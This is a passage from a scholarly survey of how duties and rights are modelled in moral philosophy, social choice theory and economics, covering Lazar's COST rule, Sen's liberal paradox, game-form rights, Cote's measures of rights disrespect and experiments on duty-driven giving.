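Tenenbaum's own approach sometimes has more difficulty than a model that multiplies the probability of a harm by its severity. In one example, you charge children to pet your llama, which you know does not spit. You then learn that one child is so allergic to llama saliva that being spat on would leave her in agony for life. You should now turn her away, although the llama is no more likely to spit than before. The multiplying model explains this easily, because the harm is greater and the probability is the same. Tenenbaum, who relies on knowledge instead of probability, has to say that because the stakes are higher, you may no longer know that the llama will not spit. Some philosophers think that knowledge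 depends on what is at stake, but this is a controversial view to rely on for such an ordinary case.

Tenenbaum therefore shows that believers in duties need a reason to make the weight of a possible violation exactly proportional to its probability. Lazar's point that greater risks show greater disrespect is not such a reason, because it implies only that the weight should rise with the probability. But the llama case suggests that the seriousness of a harm and its probability combine in some way.

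### Why prerogatives resist a single ranking

A finite weight gives the wrong kind of answer when duty is very costly. Suppose you can rescue people from a fire, but only by losing both your legs. You can do nothing (*n*), save one person (*o*) or save two (*t*), and the cost to you is the same whether you save one or two. Tenenbaum reports that many deontologists would accept verdicts with this structure:

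- R({*n*, *o*}) = {*n*, *o*}. You may save the one, but you need not.
- R({*n*, *t*}) = {*n*, *t*}. You may save the two, but you need not.
- R({*o*, *t*}) = {*t*}. If you are going to lose your legs anyway, you must save both people.
- R({*n*, *o*, *t*}) = {*n*, *t*}. You may do nothing, but you may not save only one.

The first three verdicts already rule out a complete and transitive ranking:

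1. You may choose either *n* or *o* when only those two are available, so they tie.
2. You may choose either *n* or *t* when only those two are available, so they tie.
3. Since *o* ties with *n* and *n* ties with *t*, *o* ties with *t*.
4. The model therefore permits *o* on the menu {*o*, *t*}, but the theory forbids it.

The fourth verdict also violates dominance, because *o* is forbidden on the larger menu but permitted on the smaller one, although both menus include *n*. Relativising the ranking to agents or times does not help, because all four verdicts concern the same person at the same moment.

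An incomplete ranking can match the verdicts by placing *t* above *o*, leaving *n* incomparable with both, and permitting any option that no available alternative beats. But it no longer implies that saving two people is better than doing nothing. Most people who believe in prerogatives think it is better, which is why they admire someone who saves the two.

### Requiring and justifying force

Lazar's remedy begins with three trolley cases. In the first, you may turn a trolley away from ten people even though it will then kill two others. In the second, you can stop only one of two trolleys, and you may save your son from one instead of saving ten people from the other. In the third, you may not save your son by turning a trolley so that it kills two people. If reasons had only one kind of strength, saving your son would matter more than saving ten people, and saving ten would matter more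 than not killing two, so saving your son would matter more than not killing two.

The conflict disappears if reasons have two kinds of strength. A reason has requiring force if it can make it wrong not to do what it favours, and justifying force if it can make an otherwise wrong act permissible. Saving ten people can justify killing two, but it cannot require you to let your son die. The reason not to kill two people can require you to let him die. The philosopher Joshua Gert introduced the distinction to explain practical rationality, and Lazar applies it to morality.

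Your interest in keeping your legs justifies staying out of the fire but doesn't require you to. In *Self-Ownership and Agent-Centered Options*, Lazar (2020) attributes this to your owning your interests, which gives you a say in whether they count for or against an act.

Lazar turns the idea into a rule called COST. An act is permissible if and only if every alternative with a higher expected value either would cost the agent unreasonably more or is better only because it benefits the agent. In the fire example, suppose each person saved counts 10 and the loss of your legs counts −5.

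| Act | Value | Verdict when all three are available |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | Permitted, because both better acts would cost you your legs |
| Save one | 5 | Forbidden, because saving two is better and costs you no more |
| Save two | 15 | Permitted, because nothing is better |

If you cannot save two people, no available option is better than saving one, so saving one becomes permissible. Which sacrifices are unreasonable is a further moral judgement that the numbers do not determine, and it could change if a million people were in the fire.

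The second exemption lets people sacrifice their own interests. In Lazar's *Accommodating Options*, you can either take a holiday in Fiji or pay for someone else to visit Belgium, which they would enjoy less than you would enjoy Fiji. COST permits the gift because going to Fiji is better only because of your own pleasure. A sophisticated satisficing rule that Jason Rogers proposed would require you to go to Fiji.

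Portmore's alternative solution ranks acts twice, morally and all things considered. An act is permissible unless some alternative is better on both rankings. This gives the right verdicts about the fire, but Lazar objects that it handles a different case badly. Something valuable falls from the sky, and it would give you 100 units of happiness or me 10. Portmore does not count your own happiness as a moral reason for you. If leaving the windfall for me is morally better, then taking it is permissible but selfish. If there is a separate moral reason for it to go to whoever would benefit most, then taking it is better on both rankings, and you may not give it up. The second result is clearly a problem, but Portmore could accept the first, since many people would admire you for leaving the windfall to me.

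### Lesser evils that nobody has to choose

A trolley will kill five people unless you turn it towards one. Lazar and Graham (2019), in *Deontological decision theory and lesser-evil options*, think that you may turn it but need not. COST implies that you must turn it, because doing so is better and requires no sacrifice from you.

One might reply that becoming a killer is bad for you. Lazar and Graham answer that a large enough reward could then compensate you, so you would be required to turn the trolley if someone offered you that reward. This seems wrong, because what matters is the harm to the person on the other track.

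Another reply is that doing nothing and turning the trolley are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. Lazar and Graham test this with a case in which six people are in danger and you have two unlabelled levers. Each lever kills one person on a side track, but one saves all six and the other saves only five. If doing nothing is on a par with saving six, and saving only five is worse than both, then a lever with an even chance of each result is worse than doing nothing. You would have to let all six die because you did not know which lever was better. A defender could say that saving five is also on a par with doing nothing, and is wrong only when you could knowingly save six. That works for this case, but the defender must give up the simple method of ranking each result and then averaging.

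Lazar and Graham instead add a third exemption to COST, for better alternatives that would impose unreasonable extra costs on other people. They argue that requiring someone to cause harm takes more justification than permitting it, because a requirement endorses the harm more strongly and so compromises the victim's inviolability more. They also think that someone who was merely permitted to cause harm may owe more compensation, since they had an acceptable alternative. Gordon-Solmon (2023) reports in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* that Helen Frowe disagrees and argues that we must choose the lesser evil in most such cases.

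The extra exemption handles the lever example, but Lazar and Graham are unsure whether others are needed. Lazar also offers a more general rule, which permits an act if all the reasons in its favour together outweigh the probability-weighted requiring reasons against it. This rule covers more cases but gives less guidance, because it does not explain where requiring force comes from.

### Whether these rules still maximise

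Portmore's *Position-relative consequentialism, agent-centered options, and supererogation* (2003) argues that a maximising theory can accommodate prerogatives. Lazar's *Deontological Decision Theory and Agent-Centered Options* (2017) concludes that adjusting the values is not enough and the decision rule must change too. Lazar is right if maximising means choosing what ranks highest on one complete ranking, because COST permits you to do nothing even when saving two scores 15 points more. A modeller could make the permissible acts match the top-ranked ones again by using a new ranking for each menu. But as Tenenbaum points out, acts would then lack values that stay fixed across choices and can be multiplied by probabilities.

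Portmore's two-ranking rule does maximise in Brown's weaker sense, which requires only that no available option be better than the one chosen. If "better" means better on both rankings, the combined ranking is incomplete, and the rule permits exactly its maximal options.

COST also permits any option that no alternative defeats, but defeat under this rule need not be transitive. Suppose morality can require you to lose one finger to save one person, but not two fingers to save two. If your only options are doing nothing and losing two fingers, you may do nothing. If you can also lose one finger to save one person, that option defeats doing nothing, and losing a second finger to save a second person may defeat it in turn. You must then lose two fingers, only because the one-finger option was added.

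Lazar and Graham allow that someone might stop comparing extra losses and ask only whether an alternative involves too great a loss in itself. This test would let you keep your fingers, but it would also permit you to save only one person from the fire when you could save two, because you would lose your legs in saving two. A better repair is to make a further loss harder to require the more you have already given up. You would then have to lose one finger but not two, and anyone who entered the fire would still have to save both people.

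## Rights in social choice theory

Each ranking so far has belonged to one agent or one moral theory. Economists also use rankings to model the choices of a whole society, and they derive these from the preferences of its members. Sen (1999) describes social choice theory as a general approach to evaluating and choosing between alternative social possibilities. Rights are hard to fit into this approach because some matters seem to be for one person to settle, whatever everyone else prefers.

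### Decisiveness over private matters

A social state is a description of everything relevant about a society, from the number of hospital beds to the colour of each person's bedroom walls. Everyone ranks all the social states, and a collective choice rule uses these rankings to determine which states society may choose from each menu. If the rule constructs a social ranking and selects the top-ranked states from each menu, it is a maximising model with society as the agent.

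A common objection to majority voting is that it is illiberal. Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, gives the example of someone who would rather have pink walls than white. Society should permit this even if most people would like the walls to be white.

Sen turned this idea into a condition on social choice. A person is decisive over two states, *x* and *y*, if their preference between the two settles the matter: when they prefer *x*, society never chooses *y* while *x* is available, and the reverse holds when they prefer *y*. Sen had in mind pairs of states that differ only in a private matter, such as the colour of that person's walls. He then asked whether any rule could satisfy three conditions:

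- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever preferences people have.
- The Pareto principle: if everyone prefers *x* to *y*, society never chooses *y* when *x* is available.
- Minimal liberty: at least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of states.

Sen proved that no rule can satisfy all three.

### The liberal paradox

In Sen's example there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a sexually explicit novel, and two possible readers, Prude and Lewd. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

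| | Prude's ranking | Lewd's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Third | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

1. Whether Prude reads the book or nobody does is Prude's business, so society must rank "nobody" above "Prude".
2. Whether Lewd reads it or nobody does is Lewd's business, so society must rank "Lewd" above "nobody".
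3. Both of them prefer that Prude reads it rather than Lewd, so the Pareto principle places "Prude" above "Lewd".

The result is a cycle:

Lewd reads > nobody reads > Prude reads > Lewd reads

Whatever society chooses, it should have chosen something else.

The two rights in this example both concern the state in which nobody reads the book, but the proof also works for pairs with no state in common. Let the first person be decisive over *x* and *y*, and the second over *z* and *v*. Suppose the first ranks them *v* > *x* > *y* > *z* and the second ranks them *y* > *z* > *v* > *x*. Their rights place *x* above *y* and *z* above *v*. Both people prefer *y* to *z* and *v* to *x*, which completes the cycle. If two people are decisive over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

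### Ways out of the paradox

One response is to weaken the Pareto principle, as Sen suggested. Suzumura (2007) sets out a formal version in *Choice, Opportunities, and Procedures*. Suzumura's liberal wants society to count only those of their preferences that are compatible with everyone's preferences about their own private matters. The rights in the example rank "Lewd" first, "nobody" second and "Prude" third. If Lewd is a liberal, Lewd will not want society to count the preference that Prude read the book instead. The weakened Pareto principle then no longer places "Prude" above "Lewd", so Lewd gets the book. One liberal is enough to remove the conflict in any society, if the rights do not conflict with each other. But this solution depends on people's attitudes, since a society might contain no liberals.

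Harel and Nitzan proposed in 1987 that people could exchange their rights. Prude would decide between "Lewd" and "nobody", and Lewd would decide between "Prude" and "nobody". Society would then choose "Prude", which both prefer to "Lewd". Suzumura objects that letting one person decide what another may read is paternalism. This objection seems too harsh if both have freely agreed to the exchange, since people often waive their rights. But Suzumura also shows that such exchanges can turn a consistent set of rights into an inconsistent one.

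Another response is to restrict the rights. Saari and Petron (2019) interpret Sen's cycles as a sign that people's choices impose difficulties on others. In the example, Lewd's decision to read the book rather than leave it unread moves Prude from first choice to last, and Prude's refusal to read it does the same to Lewd. One of their solutions makes people decisive only when their choices do not impose "strong negative externalities" on others. This removes the cycle, but it also removes your right when your actions most offend your neighbours, which may be when you need it most.

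Recent work on uncertainty avoids the conflict in a similar way. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) includes an axiom called Liberalism, under which society follows one person's preference between two prospects if everybody else is equally well off under both, however events turn out. This axiom and a Pareto condition for outcomes that involve no uncertainty both hold exactly when society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and society's attitude to uncertainty meets a further condition. The two principles are compatible because the axiom applies only when the choice doesn't affect how well off anybody else is. It gives Prude and Lewd no protection, since each cares what the other reads.

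### Rights that conflict without the Pareto principle

Allan Gibbard found in 1974 that a natural extension of Sen's condition is inconsistent by itself. A conformist and a nonconformist each own a white shirt and a blue one. The conformist wants the two of them to wear the same colour, and the nonconformist wants them to wear different colours. In the table, the first letter is the colour of the conformist's shirt and the second is that of the nonconformist's.

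| | Conformist | Nonconformist |
|---|---|---|
| First | WW | BW |
| Second | BB | WB |
| Third | BW | WW |
| Fourth | WB | BB |

Minimal liberty might make the conformist decisive over WW and BW, which differ only in the conformist's shirt. But BB and WB also differ only in that way, and it would be odd to let people choose their shirts only when someone else is wearing white. Gibbard therefore made everyone decisive over every pair of states that differ only in their own private matters. This gives four comparisons:

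1. When the nonconformist wears white, the conformist prefers white, so WW ranks above BW.
2. When the conformist wears blue, the nonconformist prefers white, so BW ranks above BB.
3. When the nonconformist wears blue, the conformist prefers blue, so BB ranks above WB.
4. When the conformist wears white, the nonconformist prefers blue, so WB ranks above WW.

These comparisons form a cycle, although none of them uses the Pareto principle. Suzumura explains that a rule can respect a set of rights, whatever people prefer, if and only if the protected pairs never form such a cycle involving more than one person.

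Gibbard considered a weaker right that protects a preference only if it is unconditional. The conformist and the nonconformist each have a preference about shirts that depends on what the other wears, so the weaker right restores consistency but leaves both without a protected choice of shirt.

### Fixing features of the world

Nozick replied to Sen that rights fix some features of the world when people exercise them, and do not rank social states. If I have a right to live in either Massachusetts or New York and I choose Massachusetts, every state in which I live in New York is no longer available to society. Society may then use a ranking to choose among the remaining states, if it has any choice left. This matches Nozick's rule for individuals, in which side-constraints limit the available acts and the individual uses a goal to choose among the rest.

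Game forms make this idea precise. A game form consists of a set of players, a set of strategies for each player, a set of outcomes, and a function that assigns one outcome to each combination of strategies. It does not include anyone's preferences. Peter Gärdenfors proposed a closely related model of rights in 1981, Robert Sugden used game forms explicitly in 1985, and Wulf Gaertner, Prasanta Pattanaik and Suzumura developed the approach in 1992. They describe a right by listing the strategies each person may choose and other people's duties not to interfere.

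In the shirt example, each person has two permitted strategies, wearing white and wearing blue. Tearing off the other person's shirt is not permitted.

| | Nonconformist wears white | Nonconformist wears blue |
|---|---|---|
| Conformist wears white | WW | WB |
| Conformist wears blue | BW | BB |

Every combination of choices has an outcome, so the two rights cannot conflict. Gaertner and colleagues also use the example to show that decisiveness misdescribes the right. Suppose neither person knows what the other will wear, and each chooses the shirt whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If the conformist wears white, the outcome could be WB, the conformist's worst, so the conformist wears blue. By the same reasoning the nonconformist wears white, and the outcome is BW. The conformist would have preferred WW, which differs from BW only in the conformist's own shirt. On Sen's definition,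 the conformist's right has therefore been violated, even though both people chose freely and nobody interfered.

Decisiveness can also give people more power than a right to choose their own shirt includes. If the conformist is decisive over both pairs, society cannot choose BW or WB, so the conformist can guarantee that the shirts match.

Some rights do not depend on the holder's preferences. Gaertner and colleagues imagine someone who hopes to become a martyr and so wants the state to execute them for being a Hindu. The execution would still violate their right. A game form can represent this by removing the execution from the state's permitted strategies. This is close to a side-constraint, because the limit applies to an act regardless of how anyone ranks the results.

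In the killing case, you are not permitted to kill the one, and the other killer is not permitted to kill the two. A game form that contains only permitted strategies therefore cannot describe the situation you face. The modeller has to include all the actions people can take and separately specify which are permitted. Gaertner and colleagues allow for this when they include a guest who forces his way into a party with a gun and ends up in prison.

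### The paradox returns

Game forms remove Gibbard's problem but not Sen's. *A Model for the Capability Approach* (2025) points out that Prude's and Lewd's choices are not independent in the original example, because at most one of them can read the book. Suzumura gives each of them a copy and supposes that they rank the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Lewd reads | Lewd does not read |
|---|---|---|
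| Prude reads | Prude's fourth choice, Lewd's first | Second choice of both |
| Prude does not read | Third choice of both | Prude's first choice, Lewd's fourth |

Prude prefers not to read and Lewd prefers to read, whatever the other does. If each exercises their right, only Lewd reads. This is the third choice of both, and both would prefer that only Prude read. Nozick can accept this, since he never claimed that people who exercise their rights will produce the best result. But someone who wants society to choose only unsurpassed outcomes still has to override a right.

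*Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* (2025) finds freedom and welfare more compatible. It studies mechanisms, or rules that turn people's reported preferences into outcomes, and measures a person's freedom by the menu of outcomes they can obtain by changing their own report. A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Under suitable conditions, a strategy-proof mechanism is constrained Pareto-efficient (Pareto-efficient among strategy-proof mechanisms) if and only if it maximises individuals' freedom, so that giving one person a larger menu would shrink somebody else's. This does not guarantee that people with rights will avoid outcomes they all think worse than some alternative. The result also concerns the size of people's menus, and a large menu need not include control over one's own private life.

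### Why Sen thinks outcomes still matter

Sen replied that we cannot understand liberty in terms of permitted strategies alone. A Hindu may have a right to a Hindu cremation but cannot carry it out personally. Other people respect this right by producing the outcome the person would have chosen. Gaertner and colleagues accept the point and allow someone else to act on the right-holder's behalf.

Passive smoking is a harder case because the right not to breathe other people's smoke is a right to an outcome. To write it as a game form, a modeller must work out which strategies lead to that outcome before listing the permitted ones. It may be enough to forbid smoking when someone objects, or society may have to forbid it whenever others are present.

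Gaertner and colleagues deliberately leave open how society decides which strategies to permit. Pattanaik and Suzumura later addressed this question by letting people rank outcomes paired with the procedures that produced them. For example, three children get the same shares of a cake whether their father divides it equally or they agree on an equal division themselves, but only the second procedure gives them a say. Like Sen's comprehensive outcomes, these pairs let a ranking take account of how a result came about. Society can then choose a system of rights by comparing the outcomes and procedures that each system would lead to.

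The paradox can reappear even here. In Suzumura's example, one system imposes a common religion on two people, while another lets each choose a religion and decide whether to read a book. Both people prefer the freer system, so the Pareto principle requires society to adopt it. But when they use their freedom, they reach an outcome that both consider worse than another available one.

Sen's reply convincingly explains how a legislature might decide which rights to grant, but it does not show that a right, once granted, is a position in a ranking. A law against smoking indoors may exist because of its effects and still forbid you to light a cigarette even when doing so would cause two other people to put theirs out. Nozick would also deny that people have their basic rights only because society found it best to grant them.

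### Goal rights systems

In *Rights and Agency* (1982), Sen proposed including rights in the evaluation of outcomes. A goal rights system counts the fulfilment of rights as good and their violation as bad, and assesses acts by the resulting evaluation of states. Unlike Nozick's utilitarianism of rights, it can include other goals, such as welfare. Gotoh, in *A Coherent Goals-Rights System in the Light of Political Liberalism*, adds that people's ability to exercise the same right can differ greatly with their characteristics and circumstances, so public rules must account for these differences.

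Sen's main example concerns Ali, a shopkeeper whom a racist gang plans to beat up. The police do not believe his friend Donna, and she can warn him only by breaking into Charles's office, where Ali has left a note about his movements. A utilitarian might have to count the gang's enjoyment in favour of the beating, especially if the gang is large. A strict side-constraint forbids Donna to violate Charles's privacy. Under a goal rights system, she may break in because the beating is a much worse violation than the break-in.

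This is the right answer for Donna, but a defender of side-constraints can also reach it by treating privacy as a constraint that can be outweighed. The two approaches give different answers when the violations are equally serious. In the killing case, a goal rights system that evaluates states in the same way for everyone requires you to kill, as the utilitarianism of rights does, so it does not preserve what makes something a side-constraint. Sen's evaluator-relative values can change this result, but they make the ranking agent-relative. A social ranking is supposed to be the same for everyone, so it cannot give each person's violations extra weight only when that person is choosing.

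Barrett, Petron-Brunel and Salles (2004), in *A new approach to rights in social choice theory which incorporates utilitarianism*, give a worked example of rights inside a social evaluation. They object that rights treated as constraints cannot be traded off against benefits, and do not help us compare two situations that both contain violations. Instead, they multiply each part of a person's utility by a weight that reflects the person's right to it. Suppose that person *a* produces all of society's income, and that each person has a basic right to 4 units. The weights are:

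- 1 for income to which someone has both a basic right and a property right
- ¾ for income to which they have only a basic right
- ½ for income to which they have only a property right
- ¼ for income to which they have no right

If each person's utility is the square root of their income, the best division of 50 units gives 40 to *a* and 10 to *b*. If rights were ignored, each would get 25. The property right makes a large difference, but society still takes 10 units from *a*, including 6 to which *b* has no right. Nozick would treat the property right as a limit on what anybody may take. In a later example, Barrett and colleagues give zero weight to whatever people gain by violating a right. This comes closer to a constraint, because such gains provide no reason for the violation.

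Goal rights systems also conflict with unanimity. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved that a continuous social evaluation that gives weight to anything besides welfare must sometimes violate the Pareto principle. *The Impossibility of the Almost Pareto Principles* (2025) cites their theorem alongside Sen's.

### Cote's measure of disrespect for rights

Cote agrees with Nozick that rights protect choices, but thinks game forms leave out too much. Suppose the state prevents you from carrying out the strategy "criticise the government, then join a golf club". You cannot tell from the game form whether the state has violated your freedom of speech or your freedom of association, or how seriously.

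Cote represents a right as a set of propositions like "I criticise the government". The person who holds the right must either be free to make each proposition true or have a claim that it be true. Let *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> be the *j*th right of person *i*, and let *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*) contain the propositions that the person can actually make true in state *x* and the claims that others have fulfilled. State *x* infringes the right if anything in *R*<sub>*ij*</sub> is missing from *A*<sub>*ij*</sub>(*x*). A state is liberal if it infringes nobody's rights.

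Cote's axiom, also called Liberalism, forbids society to choose an illiberal state over a liberal one. It conflicts with the Pareto principle when everybody prefers an illiberal state to a liberal one. Cote gives the example of slaves whose masters have broken them so thoroughly that they prefer servitude. The axiom rules out slavery and the Pareto principle rules out freedom, so society has no option left. Cote resolves the conflict by applying the Pareto principle only among liberal states, so that rights limit the options and welfare guides the choice among those that remain.

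Cote claims that this axiom perfectly captures Nozick's view of how rights constrain social choice. The axiom captures the priority of rights over welfare but omits part of Nozick's reply to Sen. Suppose I freely live in Massachusetts in one world and in New York in another. Both worlds can be liberal. For Nozick, my choosing Massachusetts removes the second world from the options open to society, whereas Cote's axiom leaves both available. The axiom is also compatible with an ordinary social ranking that places every liberal state above every illiberal one.

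Cote models an individual's constraints by counting only the infringements for which the agent is responsible. In the killing case, refraining then counts as liberal and killing does not, so the agent must refrain however many people the other killer will kill, as under an absolute constraint.

When no liberal state is available, society needs to know which state disrespects rights least. Cote measures how deeply a state infringes each right by the share of the right's propositions that are missing, and multiplies this share by the right's importance. Adding the results gives *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*), the overall disrespect for person *i*'s rights. For example, if free speech has an importance of 1 and the state blocks a quarter of it, while free movement has an importance of 0.5 and the state blocks half of it, the total is 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5.

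The importance of each right comes from a ranking of gambles over which rights a person keeps. Cote sets the scale so that everyone's most important natural right counts equally. One of Cote's two measures for a whole society of *n* people is then

*g*(*x*) = (1/*n*) × the sum, over all *i*, of γ(*f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*))

The function γ makes severe disrespect count more than proportionally, as squaring does. If two people each score 0.5, their squared scores average 0.25, but if one scores 1 and the other 0, the squares average 0.5. The measure therefore rates a state as more illiberal when it concentrates violations on a few people. Cote's other measure gives more weight to people whose rights the state disrespects more than other people's. Both measures use averages, so a large country does not score worse merely because it has more people.

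These measures could improve on indices that average experts' scores for very different freedoms, but they depend on how the modeller divides a right into propositions. Suppose a government bans political pamphlets but permits novels and poems. If each counts as one proposition, the ban removes a third of the right. If the modeller lists ten kinds of novel separately, the same ban removes a twelfth. Cote's framework needs a principle for choosing the propositions, just as Dietrich and List's model needs one for choosing which properties matter.

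The social measure also favours killing one person to prevent two similar killings, because fewer people then suffer a violation. Cote recognises that this measure suits an impartial observer, not an agent who must decide what to do. For agents, Cote replaces the average with a weighted sum in which infringements count for more if the agent is responsible for them. The resulting ranking is agent-relative, so it still requires you to kill one person today if you would otherwise kill two tomorrow.

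## Duties as preferences or as constraints in economic models of the individual

Theorists of social choice disagree about whether rights belong inside society's ranking or limit what society may choose. Economists face a similar question about one person's duties. They can model an honest shopkeeper as someone who dislikes cheating customers, or as someone for whom cheating is not an option. If the dislike is strong enough, both shopkeepers always charge the right price, but they can still make different decisions about what to find out. Duties can also affect how people choose when their decision may never take effect.

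### Commitment

Sen's essay "Rational Fools" (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment as reasons for helping others. You act from sympathy if you try to stop torture because hearing about it makes you ill, since your own welfare is at stake. You act from commitment if hearing about it leaves your welfare unchanged but you try to stop it because you think it is wrong.

Commitment breaks the link between what people choose and what is good for them. An economist can still construct an "as if" preference that matches a committed person's choices, but that preference no longer measures the person's welfare. Suppose you pay an extra £2 for coffee that was not grown with forced labour. If you pay it out of sympathy, an economist can infer something from the £2 about how much better off the purchase makes you. The economist may not be able to infer this if you pay it out of commitment.

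Joseph Heath's model of rational choice with deontic constraints allows for commitment by adding principles to the usual beliefs and desires. In its simplest form, the value of an act is *n*(*a*) + EU(*a*), where *n*(*a*) measures how well the act complies with the norms the person accepts, and EU(*a*) is the expected utility of its outcomes. If *n*(*a*) is −10 for a lie, the person lies only when lying raises expected utility by at least 10. The model does not multiply *n*(*a*) by the probability of any outcome, because the person has lied whatever happens next.

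### When it pays not to know

Rabin (1995), in *Moral Preferences, Moral Constraints, and Self-Serving Biases*, compares two people who might buy grapes from a grower who may be exploiting farm workers. Each values eating the grapes at 0.5, on a scale where the harm of exploitation is 1. The first person has a moral preference and subtracts the expected harm from the pleasure. The second follows a moral rule that forbids buying if the probability of harm is above 50% and otherwise ignores the harm. Both buy when the probability is 50% or less, so as long as their beliefs are fixed, an observer could not tell them apart by their choices.

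Now suppose both think exploitation is 40% likely, and someone offers them a free and completely reliable report on the grower. If they read it, there is a 60% chance they will learn the grapes are harmless and buy them.

| | Value of not reading | Value of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moral preference | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |
| Moral rule | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 |

The first person reads the report and never does harm. The second refuses to read it, buys the grapes, and has a 40% chance of doing harm.

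If both initially think exploitation is 60% likely, neither will buy without learning more. The first still wants the full report, and so buys 40% of the time and does no harm. The second prefers evidence just reassuring enough to justify buying. The ideal source for this person has an 80% chance of lowering the probability to exactly 50% and a 20% chance of proving exploitation, which averages to 60%, as rational updating requires. The second person then buys 80% of the time, and half of those purchases do harm.

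Rabin proves that, whatever information is available and whatever it costs, the person with the moral preference is never more likely to do harm than the person with the matching rule. But the rule-follower can buy less often. Suppose the probability of exploitation is just over 50%, the full report costs 0.2, and a free hint has a one-in-four chance of bringing that probability just below 50%. The person with the preference pays for the report and buys about half the time. The rule-follower uses only the hint and buys a quarter of the time, but about half of those purchases do harm.

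The two models also lead to different advice. Forcing a person to read a free report changes nothing if they treat duty as a preference, because they would have read it anyway, but it may stop them from buying if they treat duty as a constraint. Rabin also recommends getting people to think about what is fair before they know where their interests lie. In the legal experiments Rabin cites, disputes were far less costly when participants learned which side they were on after reading the case rather than before.

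Avoiding information is therefore evidence that a person does not simply want to prevent harm, but it does not prove that the motive is a constraint, because someone who feels strong guilt only when harm seems likely has the same utility function as Rabin's rule-follower. Some constraints also do not encourage ignorance. Rabin shows that the difference disappears if the rule also requires people to inform themselves as thoroughly as someone with the moral preference would. Many believers in rights would accept such a duty, and Rabin notes that negligence law already holds a company responsible for deliberately avoiding evidence that its product is dangerous.

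Later experiments suggest that people differ in whether they want to make self-serving beliefs easier to hold. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2020) let people choose between conditions that made it easier or harder to distort their beliefs in their own favour. In the published version, *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, with over 9,000 participants, more than 40% preferred to make distortion easier, even at a cost, as Rabin's rule-follower might. Another 30% preferred to make it harder, which suggests they expected to be tempted. Flörchinger (2026), in *A model of moral balancing under motivated reasoning*, treats the need for a positive self-image as the constraint, and finds that selfish behaviour increases as people become more inclined to interpret their past conduct favourably.

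### Choices that may never take effect

Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, look for duties in a different way. You receive an amount of money *w* and choose how much of it, *d*, to give to charity. With probability π your choice takes effect. Otherwise it has no consequences, and the charity receives a fixed amount *k*.

A pure consequentialist cares only about how much each side ends up with, so the expected utility of choosing *d* is

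π × *u*(*w* − *d*, *d*) + (1 − π) × *u*(*w* − *k*, *k*)

The second term does not contain *d*, so the choice of *d* cannot affect it. Multiplying the first term by a positive number does not change which *d* makes it largest. The best donation is therefore the same at every probability above zero. Chen and Schonger prove that this holds even for people who do not maximise expected utility, as long as they never choose a stochastically dominated option.

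A pure duty-follower gives duty lexical priority and uses consequences only to break ties. What duty requires does not depend on the probability π, and the argument about consequentialists applies to the ties. This person therefore does not respond to π either.

Someone with both motives may respond. Suppose this person values each unit of money kept at 1 and also gets moral satisfaction *b*(*d*) from choosing to give *d*, whether or not the choice takes effect. They maximise

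π × (*w* − *d*) + (1 − π) × (*w* − *k*) + *b*(*d*)

The probability does not multiply *b*(*d*), just as it does not multiply Heath's *n*(*a*). Let *w* be 10 and *b*(*d*) be *d* − *d*²/20. A small increase in *d* then costs π per unit in expected money and adds 1 − *d*/10 per unit in satisfaction. These are equal when *d* = 10 × (1 − π), so the person gives nothing if the choice is certain to count, 5 if there is a 50% chance, and 9 if there is a 10% chance. As π falls, a generous choice costs less in expected money but is just as satisfying. If duty and consequences favour the same donation, the probability makes no difference.

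Chen and Schonger considered modelling duty as Nozick did, by restricting the set of options. They chose a lexical preference instead because an inner constraint, unlike a budget, is not directly observable, and because a restricted set could not represent people who trade off duty against other things. The two versions' predictions differ only when every option breaches some duty, as in David's case of the two promises.

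In the laboratory experiment in Zurich, people aged 18 to 30 decided how much of their money, usually 20 Swiss francs, to give to Doctors Without Borders. They sealed their decisions in envelopes, and the spin of a wheel determined which envelopes the experimenters opened and which they shredded unread. Each choice had either a 3/16 or a 15/16 chance of taking effect. The experimenters opened the envelopes of 71 of the 264 participants and could analyse only those. These participants gave an average of 38% when the chance was low and 25% when it was high. With so few envelopes, the evidence is weak. The difference in means was significant only at the 10% level, although a test comparing medians was significant at the 5% level.

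In an online experiment, 902 people could donate part of a 50-cent bonus to the Red Cross, and the probability that their choice would count took one of five values between 1% and 100%. Average donations rose from 18% of the bonus when the choice was certain to count to 27% when it had a 1% chance. This result is statistically stronger than the laboratory result, but the experimenters saw every decision. Someone who wanted to impress them could do so at little expected cost by making a generous choice that would probably never take effect. In the laboratory, shredding the envelopes removed this motive.

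Participants might instead have been trying to give the charity a certain expected income. To test this, Chen and Schonger varied what happened to the money when a choice did not take effect. Someone with such a target should give more as π falls if the charity would otherwise get nothing, and less if it would otherwise get everything. In the laboratory, donations rose in both cases, from 28% to 40% and from 20% to 34%. Participants also spent about as long on choices that were unlikely to matter, so they did not seem to be thinking less carefully about them.

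These results suggest that some people care about what they choose as well as what results from it. They do not show whether these people feel a duty to give or enjoy thinking of themselves as generous when the expected cost is lower. The test also cannot detect people who follow Nozick's rule for side-constraints, since they respond to the probability no more than a pure consequentialist does. A change in behaviour is evidence that people are making a trade-off rather than following an absolute constraint. This does not imply that their duties are weak, because people may give less than they should when giving is expensive.

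Economists often ask participants to make many choices and then carry out only one, chosen at random. If Chen and Schonger are right, this method makes people look more generous than they are.

### Whether people have a moral type

If some people are guided by duties and others by consequences, an economist might hope to measure each person's leaning and use it to predict their other choices. Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, tested this with 593 people, mostly students, in two online sessions a week apart. They first asked participants to choose between giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and giving 2 euros to another participant, and 93% chose the charity. They excluded those who did not, and the fastest 1%, which left 548 people for the analysis.

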